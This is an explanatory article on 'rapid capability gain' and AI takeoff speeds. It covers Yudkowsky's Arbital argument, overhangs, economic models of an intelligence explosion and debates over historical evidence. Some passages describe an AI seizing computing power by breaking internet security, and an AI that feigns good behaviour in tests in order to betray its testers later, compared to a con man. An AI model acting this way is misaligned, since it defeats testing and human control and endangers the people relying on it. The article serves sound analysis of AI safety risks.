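# Rapid capability gain: the Arbital case for sudden jumps in AI ability

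## What the Arbital text says and what is in dispute

Rapid capability gain is a rise in an AI system's abilities that is too fast for people to notice, understand and respond to. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He used it on the wiki Arbital to explain why an AI that behaves well today may behave badly once it is much more capable, and why its makers should prepare for that early. The idea is part of a longer debate about AI "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Yudkowsky expects takeoff to start abruptly and be short. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano expect a more gradual takeoff, in which many systems each improve a little on the last, though even this could be very fast compared with ordinary economic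 growth.

### Arbital and its authors

Arbital's founders wanted a successor to Wikipedia. The project ended in 2017, after its contributors had published a good deal on mathematics and AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Yudkowsky alone wrote about 250,000 words, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025). *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* (2025), by the team behind LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI, credits the work of about 2015 to 2017 to Yudkowsky, Nate Soares (also of MIRI), Christiano and others. Arbital's contributors therefore included Christiano, one of the main critics of fast takeoff. By 2025 the old site barely worked, and the LessWrong team moved its public pages to LessWrong with MIRI's help. The wording of the passage on rapid capability gain did not change.

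That passage is a short section of a long page, Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*. Arbital's *By Editor* index lists Yudkowsky as the page's editor. None of its fifteen listed child pages is titled "Rapid capability gain". Yudkowsky loosely uses "advanced agent" to mean an AI powerful enough to need special safety methods and to be decisive in large-scale events. The page catalogues abilities that might make an AI advanced, along with the safety problems each one brings. It is a draft that ends with a list of topics still to fill out, including "speed surpassing human reaction times in some interesting domain". Its examples of existing AI are programs that play chess, Go and Atari games.

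### The argument, claim by claim

The section is four sentences long, and its first three are conditionals.

Yudkowsky begins with hardware. Suppose an AI's algorithms scale well, meaning that the AI performs much better with more computing power. Suppose also that it now runs on far less than it could. Its developers might be able to buy more, or the AI might understand internet security well enough to take computing power for itself. Either way, Yudkowsky writes, this "potentially implies rapid capability gain and associated context changes". The argument requires both that the AI would benefit from more computing power and that more is obtainable. A program that already plays perfect tic-tac-toe, for example, fails the first condition because extra machines can't improve its play.

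The next sentence adds a case that needs no new hardware, in which human programmers quickly make the AI's algorithms more efficient. This case does not involve an AI rewriting its own algorithms, which may surprise readers who know Yudkowsky mainly for the idea of self-improving AI.

The third sentence restates both cases in terms that a developer could check. Is the AI improving swiftly now? Or has it improved significantly as its developers added hardware, with room to add orders of magnitude more? The structure is then:

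(the AI scales well AND far more hardware is obtainable) OR (programmers are rapidly improving its algorithms) → rapid gains are possible

This extrapolates from a track record, but gains from the last tenfold increase in hardware do not guarantee similar gains from the next. "Swiftly" and "significantly" also have no numbers attached, so two people could disagree about whether the same AI meets the condition.

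Only the fourth sentence draws a practical conclusion. Rapid gains make "context disasters" more likely, and Yudkowsky calls this "a good reason to start future-proofing the safety properties early on". The four sentences contain no date, probability or rate of growth, so someone could accept them all and still think that the conditions will not hold for decades, or ever. Yudkowsky went further when he told the podcaster Sam Harris that the technical arguments justify putting a good deal of probability, though perhaps not certainty, on general AI that scales up in power within a year or less. That forecast needs separate support, and the Arbital section's reason to prepare would still hold if the forecast were wrong.

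### Routes that come from elsewhere

The page's opening summary and the pages it links to include several other routes to a fast gain. In the summary, Yudkowsky mentions "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra ability an AI gets by using its existing ability to improve itself. An AI that its makers have deliberately limited may also have unused abilities that emerge if the limits break or somebody removes them.

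The summary also mentions hardware overhang, but Yudkowsky defines the term differently from most people. He means that developers prop up an early AI with vast amounts of hardware, which the AI later learns to use more efficiently. *Hardware overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes a world that already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody writes the software, so many such systems are soon running. In both versions the computing power exists before an AI can make full use of it, but in Yudkowsky's version the extra power makes one AI more capable, while in AI Impacts' version it mostly allows more copies to run.

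Arbital's one-line summary of the linked page on the intelligence explosion describes an AI for which, for a while, each amount *x* of self-improvement triggers more than *x* of further self-improvement. Yudkowsky's fuller definition, which has opened LessWrong's *Intelligence explosion* page since February 2025, includes an AI that uses its abilities to seize the internet's computing power as well as one that edits its own code. It therefore overlaps with the hardware case in the section on rapid capability gain. The discussion of "hard takeoff" further down the LessWrong page is older wiki text that did not come from Arbital.

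Another linked page, *General intelligence*, discusses the human ability to learn far more domains than chimpanzees can, and leaves open the possibility of a "sharp jump in generality" in AI. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from self-improvement. Some hypotheses treat general intelligence as a precondition for self-improvement, but Yudkowsky writes in *Advanced agent properties* that this "is not a known fact".

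### Why the yardstick is human reaction

The summary has two entries about gains in ability, and the difference between them explains the word "rapid". The first is a gain that is substantial relative to the domains in which developers trained and checked the AI. Yudkowsky classes this as an absolute threshold because it does not depend on how capable people are, and he considers it enough to produce many context disasters. The second is a gain that is rapid relative to people's ability to react, or to learn about it and develop responses. He classes this as a relative threshold, and the danger he sees in it is more than one context disaster at a time.

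A context disaster happens when an AI behaves well during development but stops doing so after it becomes smarter or its developers release it. LessWrong's editors note that people would now call this misgeneralization. The Arbital page on the subject, also on the Alignment Forum, compares an AI becoming much smarter to switching from barrel A to barrel B. Random draws from barrel A give statistical guarantees about later draws from barrel A, but not about draws from barrel B.

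The main example is an AI with the goal of producing smiles. While the AI is weak, its best method is to make people happy, and every test goes well. Later it acquires molecular nanotechnology and can produce tiny molecular smiley faces instead, with catastrophic results. Its goal has not changed. Yudkowsky gives a semi-formal version under the name "more options, more problems". Let *V* measure outcomes by what people truly value, with zero for a world in which nobody runs the AI, and let *U* be the AI's own goal. Let π₁ be the policy that scores best on *U* among those the AI can find early on, and π₂ the best among the wider set it can find later. The disaster is the case where

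E[*V* | π₁] > 0 but E[*V* | π₂] < 0

where E is the expected value. The AI maximizes *U* throughout, and only the set of options has grown.

Yudkowsky does not spell out why speed would bunch such disasters together, but the examples suggest a mechanism. In one, extra computing power makes an AI's models of people so detailed that the models become sapient and could be mistreated. In another, it lets processes inside the AI begin to reason strategically and try to take control of it. These failures have different remedies, but a single large addition of hardware could cause both. If the hardware arrived in small steps, developers might meet one problem and stop to fix it before they met the other.

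The philosopher John Danaher asked why developers couldn't test the AI rigorously in a confined environment before letting it out. Yudkowsky replies that good behavior in such tests is almost no evidence of good intentions if the AI understands what its testers hope to see. He compares such an AI to a con man who wants to steal ten billion dollars on Wednesday and so hands over five-dollar bills on Tuesday, as an altruist also would. Danaher found this alarming because it seems to imply that no amount of empirical evidence could rule out a later betrayal. Yudkowsky accepts this for evidence from the short-term results of outward behavior, but allows that developers might learn something by logging the AI's thought processes and catching the first intention to hide them.

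The reply is convincing for an AI that deceives, but it does not cover the smile-maker or the two hardware examples, which do not require deception. Testing could work in those cases, provided that developers repeat it each time the AI becomes more capable. The speed of the gain matters most here, because a slow gain leaves time for many rounds of testing and a fast one may leave time for none. Against a deceptive AI, a slow gain helps mainly by giving people longer to catch the first attempt at concealment.

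This explains why Yudkowsky wants the safety work done early. A safety problem may need to be solved by the time an AI first acquires the relevant ability, and work that starts only when the ability appears may finish too late. The advice does not depend on believing in a fast takeoff. One commenter on the Arbital page did not accept most of Yudkowsky's specific views about which tasks would be easy or hard for AI, but still wanted control systems that "work robustly across a wide range of capability states".

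Because speed is judged against human reaction, whether a capability gain counts as rapid depends partly on who has to react. The same six-month improvement might be manageable for a company with good monitoring but far too fast for a legislature.

### What "fast" and "slow" mean

Other writers measure takeoff by its duration or by economic output. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* uses two categories with different boundaries, so a takeoff lasting several months is "moderate" for Bostrom and "hard" on LessWrong. In a February 2018 essay, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

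| Source | Fast | In between | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | minutes, hours or days | months or years | decades or centuries |
| LessWrong | minutes, days or months ("hard") | none | years or decades ("soft") |
| Christiano | output doubles in one year with no complete four-year doubling before it | none | a complete four-year doubling comes first |

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be fast by everyday standards. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's growth rate in recent decades. Christiano warned that even then the change would take only a few years and that people could easily fail to prepare. A takeoff can therefore be slow by Christiano's test and still be a rapid capability gain in Yudkowsky's sense. Christiano's test has an advantage over Bostrom's when growth speeds up steadily. If the world economy doubles in 16 years,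 then in 8, 4, 2 and 1, it is hard to say when takeoff began, and so whether it took years or decades, but it counts as slow by Christiano's test.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI, commenting on Christiano's essay in 2018, also found Bostrom's starting and finishing lines unhelpful. He considered "human-level" a poor concept and noted that "superintelligence" could mean outdoing individual people or all of humanity combined. He preferred to ask whether an AI can match an average human engineer in at least one messy, real-world scientific field, and whether it is strong enough to stop anyone else from deploying a competitor.

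More importantly, the comment addressed what the two camps disagree on. Bensinger summarized MIRI's position as the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to learn new domains as humans do, will destroy or save the world within five years of its development. Christiano was also thinking in years. Bensinger argued that Christiano and MIRI disagreed less about months versus years than about whether "proto-AGI", a system nearly as good as AGI in every strategically important ability, would come first. MIRI's disagreement with Hanson was instead about whether AGI will be a distinct piece of software invented at a particular time and place.

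Soares made a related point in a conversation that Bensinger (2018) reported in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*. Critics often took MIRI to be predicting that a single AI would suddenly become much more capable during training. Soares did expect such jumps from AIs that rewrite themselves, but he did not regard this as the central disagreement. He thought it mattered more whether progress in early AGI would come mainly from existing systems continuing along their own improvement curves or from new systems with much steeper ones. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who doubted that AI progress would be sudden, replied that by "discontinuity" she had usually meant one system doing much better than the one before it. The two sides were therefore close to asking the same question, and evidence can help answer it. If each new system is only a little better than the last, people will first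 meet its dangers in a weaker form, but if a new design can start far ahead of everything before it, the first system to show a dangerous ability may already have it at full strength.

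## Theoretical arguments: spare hardware, better algorithms and self-improvement

### Spare hardware

Suppose an AI runs on 1% of the computing power its developers could obtain, and that computing power for leading AI systems normally grows fourfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about 3.3 years (log 100 ÷ log 4). If the developers buy the rest at once, the AI gets 3.3 years of hardware growth in the time it takes to connect the machines. The 1% is only an illustration, but fourfold growth is close to the historical rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used in training has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010.

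The size of the jump depends heavily on how much hardware is idle. An AI that already runs on half the hardware its developers could obtain would gain only six months of growth from the other half. The gain also happens only once, because after the developers have bought all the hardware they can, the AI's hardware can grow no faster than the supply.

One objection is that a slightly weaker AI would have had the same opportunity earlier. Its algorithms or training data might be a little worse, but it too would improve with more machines, so its makers would have had a reason to buy them. A series of systems would then gradually use up the overhang, leaving little of it by the time the strongest system was built.

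This objection is weaker for abilities that have a threshold. An AI that almost manages to break into other people's computers gains no hardware, while a slightly better one may capture some machines and use them to attack more. A conceptual breakthrough in software could have a similar effect, because the first system built after it could make good use of spare hardware that earlier systems could not. Real thresholds are probably less sharp, though, because some computers are much easier to break into than others. A mediocre hacker would capture a few of them and alert the defenders.

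### Better algorithms

An algorithmic overhang is a set of software improvements that are within reach but that nobody has made or applied. If programmers find a way to get the same performance from a tenth of the computing power, the effect resembles having ten times as much hardware, without the need to build or connect any.

The two overhangs can also depend on each other. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has so far helped large AI systems much more than small ones. They illustrate an extreme version with the formula

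*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *C* is the AI's capability, *A* the quality of its algorithms and *T* the computing power used to train it. If *A* and *T* start out equal, a thousandfold improvement in the algorithms does nothing by itself. But it changes what new hardware can do. A tenfold increase in *T* would have raised capability tenfold with the old algorithms, and with the new ones it raises capability a hundredfold. In such a world, researchers could build up a large stock of improvements with no visible effect until the hardware arrived.

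That would support the Arbital argument but count against the view that software alone will produce a rapid gain, because progress would stall on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more ordinary explanation of the evidence. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they knew more hardware was coming, and they might have found different ones if they had expected hardware to stay fixed.

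### When improvements feed back

Both overhangs eventually run out. Self-improvement could go on for longer, because each improvement helps to find the next. Arbital's condition for an explosion, more than *x* from each *x*, is easiest to see as a series. Let the first gain be 1 unit and let each gain trigger another that is *k* times as large. After *n* rounds the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − *k*ⁿ) / (1 − *k*)

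for any *k* other than 1.

| Ratio *k* | Total after 20 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 18 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 57 | no limit |

Feedback below the threshold can still matter a great deal, since a ratio of 0.9 eventually produces a total of ten times the first gain. It is also hard to tell early whether a process near the threshold is above or below it. After five rounds, a ratio of 0.9 has produced 4.1 times the first gain and a ratio of 1.1 has produced 6.1 times. A real ratio may also change over time, so Yudkowsky's definition on LessWrong requires consistent returns "over an extended period".

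The table doesn't show how long each round takes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains why this matters using the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. There *k*, the average number of neutrons that one neutron led to, reached 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. With the same *k* but only immediate neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

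Yudkowsky didn't intend the pile as evidence about AI. He used it to pose a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, and described three possible answers:

- **A fizzle, with *k* below 1.** Suppose that work *w* on self-improvement yields only log(*w*) of further ability. A million units of work then yield about 14, and adding those 14 to the million changes the next result by almost nothing.
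- **A combustion, with *k* slightly above 1.** AI gradually does more of the world's research, and economic growth speeds up by degrees. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it.
- **An explosion, with *k* far above 1 and short rounds.** An AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals hardware that already exists, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

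Yudkowsky thought the explosion was more likely, partly because of how he interpreted human evolution. But he did not measure *k*, and he wrote that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI. He proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns so that historical evidence could rule out some of the curves. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the transition with a "reproduction number" for AI research. In that model, self-amplifying progress starts at a stability boundary rather than at a particular level of intelligence.

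### Estimating the returns

Economists have since tried to quantify the curve. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) assumes that an AI can do all the work of AI researchers and that hardware is fixed. In its simplest example, one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months and later ones are shorter still. In theory, efficiency would then become infinite after eight months.

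Eth and Davidson summarize this with a parameter *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress on fixed hardware speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if below 1. It is useful because people can estimate it from human research, before any AI takes over the work. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI put *r* at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software was about 1 to 4.

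*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) presents Davidson's next model, which uses a median *r* of 1.2. It was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson and his co-author reach 1.2 through a series of judgments. They start with 1.4 for image recognition and double it because better training also makes AI more capable. They raise the result to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. Then they lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scales of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen by 2030. Any one of these steps could be wrong by enough to move *r* across the threshold, and they use a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

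Their simulation draws *r* at random from this range, along with three other inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in the pace of progress when parallel research labor doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In about 60% of the runs, AI makes at least three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, within one year. In about 20%, it makes at least ten years' worth. Within four months, it makes at least three years' worth in about 40% of the runs and at least ten in about 10%. Forethought advises readers not to trust the exact numbers.

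The initial speed-up accounts for much of the one-year result. Because the model attributes half of recent AI progress to software, three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently, and ten years requires twenty times. In the simulation, the initial speed-up has a 60% chance of being at least six and a 17% chance of being at least twenty. The one-year results would therefore be almost the same if software kept its initial pace all year. Feedback matters more for short bursts. A constant pace would give three years of progress in four months only about 21% of the time, compared with 41% in the simulation, and could never give ten years of progress in that time.

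A single large speed-up may be nearly as important for rapid capability gain as a self-sustaining explosion. Eth and Davidson calculate that with an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year, even though progress would be slowing throughout.

### The limit from scarce computing power

Automated AI researchers would need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think of them. If the computing power for experiments is fixed, a million of these researchers could end up waiting for the same machines.

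Forethought's simulation only partly allows for this, because it assumes that thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments to some extent. The shortage therefore slows progress but never stops it. In one calculation, a 900-fold increase in research labor makes software progress about 15 times as fast. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine whether so much substitution is possible, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

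Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and the companies used more of it per employee. The strength of their response to the price change gives the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. An explosion remains possible if the elasticity is above 1, but is implausible if it is below 1 because the scarce input then limits the whole process.

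Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 when they counted computing power directly. But useful experiments may have to be nearly as large as the leading AI systems, in which case each experiment has needed more computing power as those systems have grown. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of such experiments instead, they got −0.10, which in practice means no substitution at all. They had only 27 observations and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, so the data are not enough to determine which way of counting is right.

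Eth and Davidson give several reasons to doubt that the limit would be strict. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and AI researchers could catch more bugs before running anything and stop failed tests early. Small experiments can also help predict how large systems will behave. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. All of this helps much less if the important discoveries are about what happens only at the largest scale, and Eth and Davidson acknowledge that larger AI systems might require larger experiments.

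### Newer estimates are close to the threshold

Two economic models from autumn 2026 use more recent data. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating research as a single quantity, because this implies that enough first-year students could outdo a leading AI researcher. Tadepalli separates efficiency, meaning how much research an AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do at all. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress, while if only capability improves, the AI must spread its fixed computing power over more and more tasks.

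Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They calculate a gain of about 9% per point by taking the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported and spreading it over 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the gain per point has been rising.

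| Model | What it measures | Threshold | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | software doublings per doubling of research | 1 | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | efficiency doublings per doubling of research | 1 | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) |
| Tadepalli, capability | the same for the limit set by tasks only humans can do | 1 | 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | extra research productivity per index point | 15% | 9% |

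An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency is improving, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so the true chance could be lower if that is a serious bottleneck.

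These estimates are too uncertain and too close to their thresholds to show whether an explosion will happen, but they do show that diminishing returns don't rule one out. Good's 1965 claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine able to design better machines was too strong. The claim that ideas always get harder to find too quickly for an explosion to happen is also too strong.

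A feedback loop could also be strong for a while and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They consider an AI that is good at improving only one of the two algorithms a system needs. If each algorithm initially accounts for half of the computation, even a perfect version of the one the AI can improve would only halve the total.

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) reinterprets the earlier models but gives no new probabilities to replace the 60% and 20%. In the usual equations, an *r* above 1 makes AI ability infinite at a definite date unless it hits a ceiling first. Ord points out that this result comes from treating feedback as continuous, whereas each round takes time because the next AI has to be designed and trained. If ability *A* becomes *A* + *A*² in each round, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This growth is extremely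 fast, but ability is still finite after any finite number of rounds. It could become infinite by a definite date only if the rounds shortened so quickly that infinitely many fit before that date.

Ord expects rounds to reach a minimum length, after which growth might settle into a much faster exponential and later level off. He also shows that measuring returns over a limited period can't prove whether growth will explode, because the relationship may change later. Neither point means the process would be safe or manageable. Ord notes that AI that made research ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year, without an explosion in the mathematical sense.

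### Whether a weaker self-improver comes first

Most of these models begin when AI can already do all AI research. Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff focuses on the period before that. He argues that an AI that is excellent at improving AI will come after one that is mediocre at it, which will come after one that helps only slightly. Each will speed up research somewhat. By the time the excellent one arrives, research will already be moving fast and the rest of the world will have strong AI too, so that AI will have a smaller advantage than it would have today. On this view, self-improvement makes growth accelerate, perhaps to an extreme speed, without a sudden jump.

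The feedback calculation somewhat supports this. As the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, the eventual total rises from 2 to 10 to 100. People would therefore see the effects of feedback grow before it became self-sustaining.

Yudkowsky replied in September 2021 that a continuous underlying process can still have abrupt effects, as in his earlier example of Fermi's nuclear pile. Fermi's team drew out a control rod in six-inch steps, and after each step the neutron level rose and then leveled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that the level would keep climbing, because this small additional movement would make the reaction self-sustaining.

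The example also supports Christiano, because the earlier steps gave clear warnings. But Fermi had calculated the threshold in advance, and he could choose how far to move the rod. AI developers have no comparable theory, and they can't choose how much a new idea will help. If successive systems take the ratio from 0.90 to 0.95 to 0.99, a great deal will happen before it passes 1, as Christiano argues. If one new design takes it from 0.5 to 1.1, the only warning will be an earlier AI whose further improvements doubled the gain from its first one.

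Gradual progress toward the threshold would not necessarily make later gains slower, because early systems need not use up the potential for a very fast gain. Forethought also simulated AI that contributes a little at first and more over five years, much as Christiano expects. The chance of at least three years of progress within one year was 59%, and the chance of at least ten years was 32%, higher than in the main model. Forethought suggests the chances were higher because this variant starts with better returns and more room for improvement, so the result isn't evidence that a gradual approach makes takeoff faster.

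But no simulation of this kind can settle whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right about a jump. Forethought assumes that AI progress follows smooth trends, and leaves out both a radically new kind of AI and a sudden end to progress with the current kind, so its model cannot show that progress will be smooth. Estimating the size of the step from one system to the next requires evidence about how technologies, and AI systems in particular, have actually improved.

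## Historical evidence: human evolution, economic growth and past inventions

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts over whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. They debated again in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. In 2013, MIRI published the posts and a transcript of the 2011 debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Much of the argument was about which past events count as evidence.

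Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson accepted that such loops of self-improvement exist, but he thought they usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in all of human history that had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

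Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would improve rapidly. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have had a better head start on such an important technology, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

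Hanson then said that the best competitor's lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and shrinks when competitors can copy one another or share standards. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

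Engelbart's experience is good evidence that being early with the right ideas is not enough. It is weaker evidence about an AI that does research itself, because his tools only assisted people, who still thought at their usual speed. Yudkowsky developed this point in his 2013 report, which the book reprints. People have made compounding gains from agriculture, science and computers, but they have never been able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Past growth rates therefore reflect innovators whose minds stayed the same, and Yudkowsky expected an AI that could improve its own mind to grow much faster. He wanted to reason from the causes of growth instead of from resemblances to earlier events.

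This is a good reason to distrust a simple extrapolation, but it gives no estimate of how large the change would be. Hanson also expected a large change, and had forecast that AI would shorten the world economy's doubling time to between a month and a year. The two disagreed mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be software copies of scanned human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning, which makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. Christiano took over the case for gradual change in 2018. But Hanson's argument about small insights doesn't depend on brain scans and could apply equally to language models.

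### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's best-known historical example is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor only several million years ago, and a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet only humans have built cities and visited the Moon. If a modest change in brains made such a difference, a modest change in an AI's design might also make a large difference to its abilities once the AI crossed a threshold of generality, even without self-improvement.

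Yudkowsky's 2013 report also argues from the timing of human evolution. If each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, progress should have slowed. But evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Even if it is right, it is evidence that improving brains brought good returns, not that ability jumped suddenly.

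One reply is that human success came largely from culture. AI Impacts' 2018 review *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* suggested that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to group intelligence, through innovations such as language. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a similar jump might not occur in AI. Before culture, each animal learned from scratch, and almost everything it learned was lost when it died. Once each generation could build on the last, progress was bound to speed up sharply. AI training does not lose nearly everything in this way, so it has no comparable waste to eliminate.

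Culture alone doesn't explain why human knowledge accumulates so much better than that of chimpanzees, which also live in groups and learn from one another. Something about human brains must explain the difference. General reasoning and the ability to sustain a growing culture also seem to have appeared at about the same time, and individual scientists and inventors have sometimes made enormous contributions. Yudkowsky attributes most of the human advantage to general reasoning. A small change in brains could have made culture possible, in which case the threshold would have had its effect through culture.

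Christiano replies that chimpanzees did not evolve to make technology, do science or accumulate culture, so their failure at these things tells us little about what a brain of that size could do if selection had favored them. AI developers do select for useful work, so Christiano expects an AI somewhat below human level to be almost as useful as a human-level one. AI Impacts similarly concluded that it should be possible to make agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that are humanlike but somewhat less capable.

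The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and became only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. A related discussion, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, proposes testing the intuition by breeding monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that had made the most progress towards a technological civilization. Christiano would presumably expect much smoother progress than in human evolution, while the person who proposed the experiment leaned slightly the other way. Nobody can run the experiment, so the disagreement still rests largely on intuition.

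Bensinger's description of general intelligence offers an answer to Christiano. In a 2021 discussion between Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Bensinger pointed out that humans can do biochemistry and particle physics, although neither existed in the environment in which they evolved. Evolution produced scientists without selecting for science, so AI training could also produce broad abilities that nobody was aiming for. But Christiano's argument needs the claim that direct selection for science would have produced weaker scientists earlier, and Bensinger's point doesn't refute that. Yudkowsky's own model of the difference between chimpanzees and humans is hard to assess because he thought explaining it directly would be the wrong move, according to a later exchange between him and Ngo.

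### Byrnes's new version of the threshold

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies the brain to make AI safe, has revived the threshold argument. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defends a scenario that many people had come to consider outdated, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. The jump comes from discovering a different and much more powerful kind of AI. Byrnes takes the human brain as proof that a better way of learning exists. According to the notice for *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025), he also expects large language models to plateau.

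One objection is that such a design would make so much money that somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that people could have made many years earlier. But he gives a few examples of simple ideas that people did overlook for a long time, including wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These examples don't show that thousands of well-funded researchers are likely to miss an idea worth trillions of dollars, although a design that depends on unsolved neuroscience would be much easier to miss than wheels on a suitcase.

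### Arguments for a jump at general AI

AI Impacts' 2018 review considers eleven arguments that progress will jump around the arrival of AGI, including the comparison with other hominids. The group was not convinced by any of them, but called the matter an open question.

One argument for a sudden jump is that developers who have built one AGI can quickly make a huge number of copies. AI Impacts replied that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. On this view, copying would make an existing jump more important but would not create one.

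Another argument for sudden jumps is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm, so finding it would bring most of the gain at once. AI Impacts answered that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused jumps.

A third argument is that a small improvement can make a technology much more useful if it crosses a threshold. A slightly better boat, for example, might reach an island that no earlier boat could. AI Impacts gives the hypothetical example of guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 meters per second. Manufacturers would spend up to almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump, but the value buyers got for their money would not. This holds only if manufacturers know about the threshold in advance, because otherwise they would not make the investment.

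Much of the review therefore depends on its claim that large jumps are rare in technology generally. By 2018, AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress, though it later checked many more cases.

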